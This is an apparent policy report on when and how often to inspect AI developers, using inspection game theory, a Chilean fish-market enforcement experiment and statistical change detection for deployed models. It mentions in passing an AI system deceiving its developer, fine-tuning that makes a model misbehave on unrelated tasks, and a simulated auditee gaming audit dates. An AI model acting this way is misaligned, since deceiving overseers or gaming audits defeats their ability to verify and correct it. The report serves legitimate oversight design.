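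To choose a date, the verifier can take a random number u between 0 and 1 and visit after 1 − (1−0.05u)^16 years. If u is 0.5, inspectors arrive after four months.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, show that the best date for a visit the operator can see is (1−β)/(2−β), which gives a delay of 1/(2−β). The table compares visible and hidden visits as shares of the period, with α at 0.05 for the hidden visit.

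| Miss probability | Best date if the operator sees the visit | Expected delay | Latest date for a hidden visit | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 64% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 56% | 56% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 40% | 61% |

Visits should come earlier when the test is worse, because a violation that began at the start of the year may be missed at the visit and last until the end of the year. A verifier that used Diamond's timing with the running example's test would allow a delay of 49% instead of 45%. Hiding the visit also helps less when the test is worse, and at β = 0.5 it shortens the delay by only six percentage points.

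Krieger studies the case where a verifier can make a perfect inspection only on certain dates. If those dates are the ends of the first three quarters, the verifier should choose them with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the expected delay is 46% of the year. With twelve evenly spaced dates it is 39%, so choosing among monthly dates gives most of the benefit of choosing any day.

Shorter detection delays can also deter violations. Avenhaus and Krieger show that the operator complies if the expected delay is shorter than the penalty for a discovered violation divided by the yearly gain from violating. Suppose that gain is 100 units. With β at 0.2, the penalty must exceed 56 units to deter an operator that can see the visit, but only about 45 if the visit is hidden. In their models, the timing that minimises the delay is also suitable for deterrence, so the verifier can use one schedule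 for both.

### Several visits

More visits shorten the expected delay in detecting a violation, but each additional visit helps less than the one before. If tests never raise false alarms and miss 20% of violations, a second hidden visit cuts the delay from 45% of the year to 28%. If the operator sees the visits, the delay with k visits is 1/(1 + k(1−β)) of the year, where β is the chance that a test misses a violation. With two visits and the same 20% miss rate, that is 38%.

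That formula depends only on the number of visits multiplied by the chance of detection at each visit. In Avenhaus and Krieger's example of seals on 100 casks of spent nuclear fuel, checking 78 seals on one visit gives the same delay as checking 39 on each of two visits, so the choice depends on travel and other fixed costs. When visits are hidden, thoroughness helps slightly more. One visit that catches 80% of violations allows a delay of 45%, compared with 50% for two visits that catch 40% each.

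The best timing changes if the harm doesn't grow with time. In a game that Dresher published at the RAND Corporation in 1962, an illegal act does the same harm whenever it happens, and inspectors can catch it only in the period when it occurs. The operator sees each visit and can count how many are left. This game is recursive, meaning that after each period the players face a smaller version of the same game, so game theorists can solve it by working backwards from the end.

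Suppose there are two half-years, one visit and a perfect test, with the same gain of 10 from a violation and penalty of 50 if it is caught. If the verifier visits in the first half, the operator can safely violate in the second and gain 10. If it doesn't, the visit must come in the second half, so the operator complies and gains nothing. If p is the probability of a first-half visit, waiting is therefore worth 10p to the operator on average, and violating at once is worth 10 − 50p. The two are equal when p is 1/6, so the verifier should save its visit for the second half five times out of six.

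For n periods and m visits, let w(n, m) be the operator's expected gain. The verifier chooses p so that violating now and waiting are equally good:

w(n, m) = g − pF = p × w(n−1, m−1) + (1−p) × w(n−1, m)

The calculation starts from two simple cases. With no visits left, the operator gains g. With as many visits as periods, it gains nothing. For four quarters, the results are:

| Visits available | Chance of a visit in the first quarter | Operator's expected gain |
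|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 3.75 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |

A verifier with a single visit uses it in the last quarter 62.5% of the time, the opposite of Diamond's advice to visit early. An unused visit continues to deter one-off acts, but continuing harm builds up until the verifier visits. A verifier should therefore save visits for later if it fears an act such as the theft of a model, and use them earlier if it fears a long undeclared training run.

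Von Stengel extends Dresher's game to operators who violate several times, for example by stealing nuclear material in stages. The verifier usually doesn't know how many violations have already succeeded, but its best probabilities of inspecting don't depend on that number. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the operator would have gained from it. A flat fine would not meet that condition if the last violation in a series were worth far more than the others.

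Von Stengel also shows that if the verifier commits to these probabilities, the operator complies while any visits remain and violates once they run out. A fixed quota of visits is therefore a weakness when the operator can count them. As a possible extension, he suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of visits and use a public random draw.

A separate draw in each quarter would remove the safe period after the last visit. With a perfect test, a visit probability just above 20% per quarter deters the operator in the example. That averages about 0.8 visits a year, fewer than the quota of one that left the operator an expected gain of 3.75 units. The verifier must have enough staff for a year in which all four quarters are drawn, which is easier if it inspects many sites. Independent draws are less suitable when a violation does continuing harm. If visits come at random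 moments, averaging one a year, and each has a 20% chance of missing the violation, a violation that starts on 1 January lasts for 69% of the year on average.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

**Hidden visits.** The operator will normally see a physical visit, because inspectors can't enter a data centre unless somebody lets them in. The expected delay for one visit is then 56% of the period instead of 45%, and Avenhaus and Krieger find that choosing its date at random brings no further benefit. Remote checks are easier to hide. A verifier could examine power readings or rerun a sample of recorded jobs without revealing when, but only if it received the data continuously, since requesting the data for each check would reveal the check.

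Nuclear plants take a yearly inventory of their material, and the timing models treat it as certain to reveal a violation. AI has no equivalent check. If the year-end audit can also miss violations, the delays above are underestimates, and a violation may continue into the next year.

**A credible penalty.** The penalty in the compliance condition is the amount the operator expects to pay if caught. If half of all detected violations go unpunished, a 50-unit penalty becomes an expected penalty of 25, and the verifier has to inspect 50% of the time instead of 25%. At β = 0.2, no inspection rate can deter an operator whose gain is more than 80% of the expected penalty. That could easily happen if a violation gave a company a lead over its competitors, or if the operator were a state with powerful allies. Evaluators who work inside a company by invitation can't impose fines, so deterrence depends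 on how others respond to their reports.

**Zero-sum payoffs.** In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. The timing models are zero-sum because they count only the delay, which the operator wants to lengthen and the verifier wants to shorten. Avenhaus and Krieger call this a second-best approach, adopted because practitioners had not estimated the real gains and losses. It fits AI imperfectly, since a developer might save a few weeks by skipping a safety test that protects millions of people, and both sides lose from a false alarm. But the limit on the delay doesn't depend on the operator's motives. If the visit is hidden and the error probabilities are right, no starting date gives an expected delay above 45%. Predictions about how often operators will violate are much less reliable, because they require knowing each side's payoffs.

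Penalties cannot deter a fault that nobody knows about, and random timing is slightly worse than a fixed mid-year visit for faults that arise by chance. If such a fault is equally likely to begin on any day and β is 0.2, the average delay before detection is 30% of the year with a mid-year visit and 35% with Rothenstein and Zamir's random timing. But an operator that knew about the mid-year visit could start a violation on 1 January and expect it to go undetected for 60% of the year. Random timing therefore gives the shorter average delay if more than about a quarter of violations are deliberate.

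## When do announced reviews work better than surprise visits?

Announced reviews work better when a verifier mainly wants information, when it is tracking progress towards a goal, or when nobody would trust it to keep to a random schedule. Surprise visits work better when an operator has to make an effort every day and could tidy up before an expected visit. A large experiment in Chilean fish markets supports surprise visits. AI companies are harder to visit without warning, so a random date with short notice may be the best a verifier can do.

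The timing games in the last section measure only how long a violation lasts. The three models below add what the verifier learns, what kind of work the operator does, and whether the verifier keeps its promises. They are proofs about abstract inspectors and firms, so applying them to AI is an inference.

### Visits for information and visits for effort

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose quality is good or bad. Shocks arrive at random, and the harder the firm works, the more likely its quality is to be good after each one. A verifier wants the firm to work as hard as it can at all times and commits to an inspection schedule in advance. Inspections never err, and the verifier publishes the results. There are no fines, so the firm works only because a good reputation earns it more.

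If the verifier cares only about effort, it should visit at random, with the same chance of a visit on any day. Under a fixed schedule, the firm has least reason to work just after a visit, because a shock may undo its work before the next one. The verifier has to schedule visits close enough together to motivate the firm even then, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary later on. With random visits, the incentive is the same every day, so the verifier can make it just strong enough.

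Let T be the time until the next visit, s the number of shocks per year, and r the rate at which the firm discounts future income. The firm's effort sets the chance that a shock leaves its quality good. Let k be what it would cost per year to raise that chance from zero to 100%, as a share of what the firm gains per year from a good reputation instead of a bad one. A 50% chance costs half as much. The firm makes a full effort if, at every moment:

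average of e^(−(r+s)T) ≥ k(r+s)/s

The left side is the weight the firm gives to the next visit. A distant visit counts for less because later income is worth less and because a shock may change the firm's quality before then.

In one of the paper's illustrations, r is 0.1, s is 1 and k is 0.2, so the right side is 0.22. If time is in years, inspectors on a fixed schedule must visit every 16.5 months, while random visits need to average only one every 39 months. Surprise visits would therefore be the cheaper way to keep the firm working even if each cost twice as much as an announced one.

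Random visits provide less information than visits at fixed intervals, because some of them come when the verifier is already fairly sure of the firm's quality. Suppose full effort gives the firm a 50% chance of good quality after each shock. A firm found to be good is still good with 96% probability a month later, so a visit then would reveal little. After a year the probability is 68%, and a visit would reveal much more. If the verifier wants only information, it should wait a fixed time for its uncertainty to build up and then inspect.

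If it wants both, the best policy can be a mixture. After each inspection, the firm gets a quiet period with no visits. When that ends, the verifier inspects some firms at once and moves the others to a pool from which it draws visits at random. The condition above determines how many it has to inspect at once:

| Quiet period | Share inspected as soon as it ends | Average time between visits |
|---|---|---|
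| None | 0% | 39 months |
| 6 months | 21% | 37 months |
| 12 months | 57% | 29 months |
| 16.5 months | 100% | 16.5 months |

A six-month quiet period requires about 5% more visits than a purely random schedule, while a year-long one requires about a third more. The verifier can therefore avoid the least informative visits with few extra visits overall, if the quiet period isn't too long.

Varas and colleagues prove that when information has some value, fixed dates work better if inspections are cheap, and random dates work better if they are expensive. When inspections are cheap, the verifier makes so many for information that the firm works hard even if it knows the dates. When they are expensive, the verifier makes fewer and has to get as much effort as possible from the firm with each one.

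Varas and colleagues cite earlier work by the economist Edward Lazear that reached the opposite conclusion, that predictable monitoring is best when monitoring is very expensive. The conclusions differ because Varas and colleagues assume that the verifier pays for enough visits to keep every firm working, whereas Lazear asks how to get the most compliance from a limited number. The operators in the last section comply if the chance of a visit is at least 25%. If a verifier can make only one visit per period and spreads it evenly over ten sites, each site has a 10% chance of a visit and nobody is deterred. If it announces that it will pick at random from a list of four sites, each of those has a 25% chance and their operators comply. In this case the verifier should announce where it may go and keep the final choice secret.

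One AI example is the duty to secure model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Security gets worse as staff and software change, and with a day's notice a company can fix some lapses, such as old access permissions. Under the inspection model, random visits would therefore work better, with a period of no visits after each thorough audit. A government deciding whether to let the company train a more capable AI system would also want a review shortly before the decision, and could announce that one.

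The model assumes that inspectors make no mistakes and that their findings are published. Both assumptions fit this duty poorly, because inspectors do make mistakes and publishing security weaknesses would help thieves. The verifier could publish a grade instead, but customers would have to care about it, because reputation is the firm's only reason to work in this model. Varas and colleagues expect limited fines to make fixed reviews more attractive by giving the firm another reason to work between visits.

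### Progress and prevention

The best timing also depends on whether the operator is trying to achieve something or prevent something. If the verifier can commit to a schedule, fixed dates give the best incentives when the operator must achieve a breakthrough, and random dates are best when it must avoid a breakdown, according to a result summarised in *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024).

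Announced reviews can work better than surprise visits when a breakthrough or breakdown may end the project before the inspectors arrive. Suppose a team that works properly on a new safeguard has a 39% chance of finishing within a year, while a team that neglects the work never finishes. If the verifier announces a review in a year's time, it will have to review only 61% of the hard-working teams but all of the negligent ones. Waiting therefore saves the verifier money. Random dates would save less because some reviews would happen earlier, when fewer teams had finished.

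Now suppose the team guards model weights, and neglect gives thieves a 39% chance of stealing them within a year. A careful team will reach the review without a theft, so the verifier always has to pay for the review. But a careless team has only a 61% chance of reaching it without a theft, so a distant review worries that team less. The verifier needs the team to expect at every moment that inspectors might come soon, and random visits are the cheapest way to do that.

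If a company has promised to build stronger protection for its model weights, the verifier could review its progress on announced dates. Until the new protection is in place, the verifier would still need to check the existing protection through random visits.

Surprise matters less if evidence of a violation lasts. Under a limit on computing, an operator that knew the date of a visit could stop a prohibited training run the night before. If its chips keep records that it cannot alter, like those Shavit proposed, inspectors could still find the run during an announced visit, though perhaps too late to prevent the harm. If the operator can delete the records, the verifier needs surprise visits or a constant feed of data from outside the chips.

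### When nobody trusts the random draw

Achim and Knoepfle study a verifier that cannot commit to random visits, so it may skip some to save money without the operator noticing.

In their model, the operator always knows whether it is complying and reports this to the verifier. Effort makes compliance likelier but can't guarantee it. The verifier can inspect at a cost and impose fines up to a limit. The best arrangement they find for the verifier works as follows:

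- While the operator reports that it is complying, inspectors come at fixed intervals and it pays no fines.
- If it admits a lapse, inspections stop. It pays a fine at once and a further amount for as long as the lapse lasts.
- If inspectors find a lapse that it hid, it pays the maximum.
- If the verifier misses an expected visit, the operator concludes that nobody is watching and stops making an effort.

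The last rule gives the verifier a strong reason to carry out every visit, because on a fixed schedule the operator notices a missed one immediately. If the dates are random and secret, the operator can't tell whether inspectors skipped a visit or none was drawn for that day. The verifier then needs another strong reason to keep inspecting, and Achim and Knoepfle prove that providing one cancels any saving from random dates.

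Fixed dates are best here because the verifier can't commit to an inspection policy in advance. If it could, random inspections would cost less, even if operators report their own lapses. Honest reports also remove the main argument for fixed dates in the model by Varas and colleagues, because a verifier that already knows whether the operator is complying doesn't need visits for information.

Under the paper's formulas, commitment can more than halve the frequency of inspections. Suppose effort costs the operator 1 unit a year, the operator discounts the future at 10% a year, and the heaviest penalty is 15 units. Suppose also that shocks come once a year on average and effort preserves compliance after 90% of them. Without commitment, inspectors have to visit every 11 months while the operator reports compliance, but with it, random visits averaging one every 27 months are enough.

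Commitment becomes more valuable when conditions change quickly. With five shocks a year, the average random interval grows to 39 months, while the fixed interval shrinks to less than five months because an operator that hides a lapse has a good chance of being compliant again before the next visit. A verifier of AI companies, whose systems change often, would therefore gain more from credibly committing to random inspection dates than a verifier of industries that change slowly.

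The fine for admitting a lapse has to rise as the next visit approaches, so that reporting today is cheaper than keeping quiet and hoping to fix the problem in time. In the first version of the example, with one shock a year, the fine starts at zero just after a visit and reaches about 2 units just before the next. Achim and Knoepfle note that the US Environmental Protection Agency similarly reduces penalties for companies that disclose violations early.

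The matching duty for AI developers is incident reporting. A developer that discovers its monitor has stopped covering some of its agents could report this promptly, pay a reduced penalty and face no routine inspections of that monitor until it has fixed the fault. Inspectors would still regularly visit developers that report nothing. The inspection model applies only to faults that the developer knows about. A developer can honestly report that all is well while an AI system deceives it, and a higher penalty would not reveal the deception.

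Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make random visits credible. One is to have separate bodies schedule the visits and carry them out. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the national supervisor schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out, so the scheduler doesn't save money by skipping a visit. The other is to inspect a fixed share of a large group and publish the results, so everyone can count the visits. The second method would suit hundreds of data centres better than a handful of frontier developers. For those developers, a separate scheduling body or a public proof of each random draw would be more convincing.

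### What happened in Chilean fish markets

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) describes an experiment in which the national fisheries service sent inspectors to randomly chosen street markets to penalise vendors who broke the ban. The service also randomly varied how often inspectors came and how predictable their visits were. Some areas got a campaign asking consumers not to buy hake, either instead of inspections or as well as them. The study covered 280 markets in 70 municipalities, including every market in central Chile outside Santiago.

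Official records would have missed sales that vendors hid from inspectors. The researchers therefore sent trained "mystery shoppers", who looked like ordinary customers and tried to buy hake.

Sales fell everywhere during the ban, but they fell twice as much in areas with inspections or the campaign as in areas with neither. Inspections reduced sales slightly more than the campaign did. Many vendors took hake off display but still sold it to the shoppers. Others put it on ice and claimed it dated from August, when selling it was legal.

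Predictable visits were not effective, because vendors found it easier to hide or freeze their fish. Unpredictable and less frequent visits greatly reduced sales, even after the researchers allowed for hidden sales. More frequent visits backfired. The service had hoped they would stop vendors from moving sales to other days or nearby markets, but Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak conclude that vendors learned the inspectors' routines faster as a result.

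The formulas in earlier sections treat the miss probability, β, as fixed, so they leave out this kind of learning. If a verifier doubles the chance of a visit from 25% to 50%, but the operator learns enough to raise β from 0.2 to 0.6, the chance of getting caught stays at 20%. A verifier that inspects AI systems more often should therefore also vary what it checks.

This experiment is stronger evidence than a model because vendors faced actual penalties and markets were randomly assigned to inspection schedules. But a small fish vendor can hide a day's stock under a counter, while a large data centre can't move its chips so easily. An AI company can, however, change a software setting even faster than a vendor can hide fish. The two cases are more alike in how hard it is to measure compliance. Inspectors' own reports would have overstated the ban's success, so an AI verifier should also test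 products through ordinary customer accounts that the company can't recognise.

The consumer campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the most effective inspections and was almost as cost-effective. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019) reports that the government chose to expand the campaign because it was simpler to run. An agency may therefore choose a weaker policy over good random inspections because the weaker one is easier to manage.

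For AI audits, the evidence on secrecy comes from simulation. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a simulated company that knew the audit dates could always avoid detection by reporting honestly only on those dates. It could no longer be sure of avoiding detection when the auditor set the dates by a random draw and kept the draw private.

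### What surprise costs

A visit is a surprise only if inspectors can get in soon after they arrive. If the operator can keep them waiting for a day while its lawyers check their papers, it has a day's notice. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access rights, security rules and legal protections in advance, and they suggest standard contracts to save time. For surprise visits, the agreement would also need a limit on how long inspectors can be kept waiting and a rule that they record every refusal.

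Trade secrets are harder to protect during a surprise visit. Evaluators on site may see sensitive information by accident, and staff who didn't expect them have had no chance to move unrelated work out of sight. Charnock and colleagues list several protections, including supervising evaluators, keeping them away from operations they aren't assessing, and limiting what they can take off site. A company could prepare a separate room and vetted laptops long before it knew the date, but it would find it harder to have a knowledgeable supervisor available on every day a visit might happen.

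Surprise visits can also be unsafe. Inspectors in a data centre work near high-voltage equipment and need an escort who knows the building. If they test a live monitoring system without telling anyone, the security team may mistake the test for a real attack and shut down systems that customers depend on. The verifier could tell one or two senior people at the company, who could prevent a shutdown without warning the staff under test. Those people could leak the date, so the verifier should choose them from outside the team that runs the monitor.

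Any assessment takes staff on both sides away from other work, but an announced visit lets the company choose a quiet week and have the right engineers present. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a company liaison to coordinate the work. For surprise visits, the company would need a rota of liaisons on call. In the example from Varas and colleagues, the savings from surprise visits would cover these extra costs as long as the price of a visit no more than doubled. But that model counts only the verifier's costs, so a regulator should add the burden on the operator before comparing the two kinds of visit.

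Some tests can't be a surprise because they need the operator's help. The operator may have to supply a version of a model without its usual safeguards, reserve chips for rerunning old jobs, or switch off servers so that inspectors can open them. Inspectors can still announce the date and keep the content secret. The operator would know that they want 200 chips and two engineers on Tuesday, but not which racks they will open or which jobs they will rerun. This works well for evidence that the operator can't alter in time, but badly for conduct that it can improve for a day, such as how quickly staff respond to alarms.

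### Short notice and permanent presence

The IAEA uses a compromise called a short-notice random inspection at some plants that make reactor fuel. The operator regularly enters its stocks and shipments in an electronic "mailbox" and keeps the material on site for an agreed time. Inspectors choose a date at random, give little warning and compare the material with the latest entries. The warning gives the plant time to find escorts and prepare equipment, but the operator can't change the entries it has already made.

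An AI data centre could do the same with its chip inventory and list of jobs. Inspectors who arrived with a day's notice would check the site against entries the operator made before it knew they were coming. If the operator had removed some chips, it would have to bring them back within a day or explain why they were missing. However, replicas like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme could still pass the inspection.

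The notice has to be shorter than the time an operator needs to hide the violation. In the deterrence example, if a day's warning lets an operator hide half of the violations that inspectors would otherwise have found, the chance of a visit in each period has to rise from 25% to 50% to deter violations. If the operator can hide only a fifth of them, 31% is enough. A day's notice may be short enough to catch thousands of missing chips, which take time to move, but it is far too long for checking an agent's permissions unless the company keeps a record of every change and cannot edit that record.

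For conduct that can change in minutes, the remaining option is to keep inspectors on site all the time. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment more generally, because AI capabilities are advancing quickly. A permanent team also avoids some of the difficulties of surprise visits, because the company vets the inspectors once and has a room and escorts ready every day.

Such a team can still use surprise by deciding each morning which system to examine and telling nobody beforehand. The team also eases the commitment problem, because a company can see whether the evaluators are present. The company can't see how carefully they examine its systems, so the body that employs them would have to check their work. If the team chose systems at random and recorded each draw, that body could confirm that nobody had skipped the difficult ones.

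## How should re-checks follow systems that keep changing?

A verifier should inspect soon after changes that are likely to cause a violation, and also make some scheduled or random visits to catch changes it never hears about. Inspecting in response to changes saves money only if the verifier can tell risky changes from harmless ones. In the example below, inspecting after every update costs more than ignoring updates and visiting on a fixed schedule. Outsiders can now detect many unannounced changes to a model for a few dollars a year, but these tests show only that something has changed, not whether the change broke a rule.

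### What can change after an inspection

An inspection result describes one system in one configuration, tested with the methods of the day. Several kinds of change can put it out of date:

| What changes | Example | Who usually knows first |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name | Provider |
| Fine-tuning | A hospital trains the model further on its own records | Customer |
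| Tools and surrounding software | An agent gets internet access | Operator |
| Safeguards | A filter for dangerous requests becomes less strict | Operator |
| Users | A tool for staff opens to the public | Operator |
| Testers' skill | A new way of prompting reveals an old ability | Testers |

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that current rules mostly concern the model's weights, although many changes happen in the system around the model. That system includes the model's standing instructions (its system prompt), its filters, and the software that decides which model answers a request.

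Such changes can be serious. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic also made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model.

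Further training can also change behavior it wasn't meant to affect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites research in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated questions. Kaplan also cites findings that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training. Inspectors who retest only the task an update was meant to improve could miss these side effects.

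### How quickly results go out of date

A verifier should set separate expiry dates for findings about a deployed system and findings about what a company's best models can do. The first kind holds until somebody changes the system, while the second expires when the company builds a better model, even if every older model stays unchanged.

The best-known measure of progress between models is the METR time horizon described earlier. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated a doubling time of about four months for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. If horizons double every four months, the best models a year from now will manage tasks eight times as long as today's, or 17 times as long if horizons double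 every 89 days. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its measure can't show whether the newest models still follow the trend.

A verifier can use such a trend to estimate how soon a company's models will reach a limit:

time to reach the limit = doubling time × log₂(limit / latest measurement)

In the earlier example, a rule requires extra safeguards above 50 hours. METR's usual method estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a four-month doubling time, OpenAI's models would reach 50 hours in just under nine months. But METR's interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, so it could take anywhere from six weeks to thirteen months. In this case, uncertainty in the measurement matters more than uncertainty in the trend.

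These dates apply to new models. A model already in use doesn't follow the trend, although new tools can improve it. The yearly retests of frozen copies suggested earlier can show what better testing reveals.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that the timing of an assessment should depend on whether the developer can reverse a release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not weights it has published, so the last useful inspection of an open-weight model is the one before release.

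### Calendar visits and triggered visits

The laws and company policies described earlier often use updates as triggers for new checks. To see when this is worthwhile, suppose an operator makes six evenly spaced updates a year, each with a 3% chance of introducing a violation. As before, a visit costs 3 units, an undetected violation costs 100 units a year, and inspectors miss 20% of violations. We leave out false alarms.

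There are 0.18 violations a year on average. By the earlier cost formula, the best calendar schedule has a visit every 5.7 months and costs 12.7 units a year. Inspecting after every update costs 18 units a year for the visits alone. Inspectors catch 80% of violations at once, and the rest last until a later visit, which adds 0.75 units. Violations are found very quickly this way, but the visits cost too much, bringing the total to 18.8 units a year.

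Now suppose the updates carry different risks. Two major updates, six months apart, each have an 8% chance of introducing a violation, and four minor ones each have a 0.5% chance, so there are still 0.18 violations a year on average. If inspectors visit only after the major updates, the visits cost 6 units. Violations from major updates that inspectors miss the first time cost 2, and violations from minor updates cost 0.75, for a total of about 8.8.

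| Schedule | Six equal updates | Two major and four minor updates |
|---|---|---|
| Best calendar, ignoring updates | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| After every update | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| After two updates a year, six months apart | 11.3 | 8.8 (the major ones) |

Even when all updates are equally risky, two visits timed just after an update do slightly better than visits on a fixed calendar, because violations in this example begin only with updates. But most of the saving comes from knowing which updates are risky.

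A verifier can work out how risky an update must be to justify an extra visit. Suppose the next visit is six months away. If the update has introduced a violation, an extra visit now has a 0.8 chance of ending it. Ending it now avoids an average of 7.5 months of harm, made up of the six months until the next visit and another 1.5 months because later visits may miss the violation. At 100 units of harm per year, the expected saving is 0.8 × 100 × 0.625, or 50 units per violation, so a visit costing 3 units is worthwhile if the update has more than a 6% chance of causing one. An update with an 8% chance therefore justifies a visit. A single update with a 3% chance does not, but three of them together do, because their combined risk is about 9%.

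### Detecting a change week by week

A verifier can test a system regularly and look for a shift in the results, rather than wait for news of an update. Statisticians call this quickest change detection. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a change without raising too many false alarms.

Suppose inspectors run 100 probes a week against a safeguard. As in the earlier example of Wald's test, a failure rate of 2% is acceptable and 6% is a violation. Under Shiryaev's rule, named after the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, the verifier updates its belief every week in three steps:

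1. Add the chance that a violation began this week. At 0.2 violations a year, that is about 0.4%.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to the week's results.
3. Raise an alarm if the belief has passed a chosen limit.

If the belief starts at 2.3%, the level after a clean inspection, six failures in 100 probes raise it to 28%, because that result is 14.5 times as likely at a failure rate of 6% as at 2%. A second week with six failures raises it to 85%, and a third to 99%. If the first week had brought only two failures, the belief would have fallen to 0.4%. With the limit at 95%, no more than one alarm in 20 should be false if the estimates are right.

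Shiryaev's rule requires an estimate of how often violations begin. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", doesn't. The verifier keeps a score that starts at zero:

1. Add 1.10 for every failure and subtract 0.042 for every success. These are the logarithms of the factors in Wald's test.
2. If the score is below zero at the end of the week, set it back to zero.
3. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 5.

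Without the reset, a long good record would build up a large negative score, which a new fault would have to cancel before anyone noticed it. In this illustration the fault begins after the third week:

| Week | Failures | Change in score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 7 | +3.8 | 5.3 (alarm) |

At a failure rate of 6%, the score rises by 2.7 a week on average. It takes closer to three weeks to reach 5 than the two this rate implies, because inspectors add up the results only once a week and a week with few failures can lower the score. If nothing has changed, false alarms are at least e⁵ (about 148) weeks apart on average. Raising the limit from 5 to 6 would multiply that minimum by about 2.7 and delay detection by less than three days.

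Smaller changes take much longer to find. If the failure rate rose only to 4%, the score would climb by 0.4 a week on average, and detection would take about two months. The verifier has to decide in advance what size of change to look for. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*, study the case where the verifier knows only the range of possible changes. If one of these changes meets a precise definition of hardest to detect, the verifier can design the test for that one and still detect the others. If any failure rate of 6% or more counted as a violation, the verifier would design the test for 6%.

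### When each observation costs money

Probes take money and staff time, so a verifier may want to skip some while all seems well. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) adds a second, lower limit to Shiryaev's rule. The verifier stops observing when its belief that the system has changed falls below this limit. The belief then rises without new observations, because a change may have happened in the meantime, and the verifier resumes observing once the belief is back above the lower limit. In practice the verifier can set the two limits separately, the upper one by the false alarms it can accept and the lower one by its budget.

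In the example, a quiet week leaves the belief at 0.4%. With a lower limit of 2%, the verifier would pause for about four weeks, running only a fifth of the probes but finding a new fault about two weeks later on average. With a lower limit of 0.8%, it would test every other week and find the fault only about half a week later. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a review, reports a better tradeoff for normally distributed data, where cutting observations by more than half lengthened the delay by at most 10%.

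Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, adapt CUSUM in a similar way, pausing observations for longer the further the score falls below zero. In their numerical results, this works much better than skipping observations at random, because the pauses come when a change looks least likely.

All these methods assume that the change doesn't depend on the testing. An operator that could see the probes had stopped might choose that moment to commit a violation, which is another reason to test through customer accounts it can't recognise.

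*When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025) studies a related problem in economics. A decision-maker chooses when to learn about a state that switches back and forth between two values, and how much to learn each time. Each update has a fixed cost, plus a cost that rises with how much it reveals. Barilla proves that under the best plan, the decision-maker eventually either stops learning altogether or updates at regular intervals.

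This differs from the earlier cost formula, in which a violation lasts until somebody finds it. If violations begin at a rate of 0.2 a year and routine updates end them at a rate of 0.8 a year, the verifier's belief that the system is in violation levels off at 20%, however long the verifier waits. More frequent change means there is more to learn, but each finding is useful for less time. Barilla shows that greater volatility can make learning either more or less frequent, so the fastest-changing system may not warrant the most visits.

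His model also contains "learning traps", in which a decision-maker who starts out very uncertain may never find the first update worth its price. One who starts with better information would keep buying updates forever. For AI, this suggests that paying for a thorough first inspection could make a lasting programme worthwhile, though the model doesn't include an operator who reacts to being inspected.

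### Detecting unannounced changes from outside

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company still serves the model it tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the models. All nine gave their models version names or dates, and seven published numerical safety results. But none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the safety documents. One rater scored the companies from public information, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

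A name can stay the same while the model changes. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of "deepseek-chat", a name DeepSeek has used for several successive versions since May 2024. Only two of the nine companies published a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word), along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. On deliberately altered models, it detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

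They then checked 189 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Almost all affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be stable. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. So nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the method missed.

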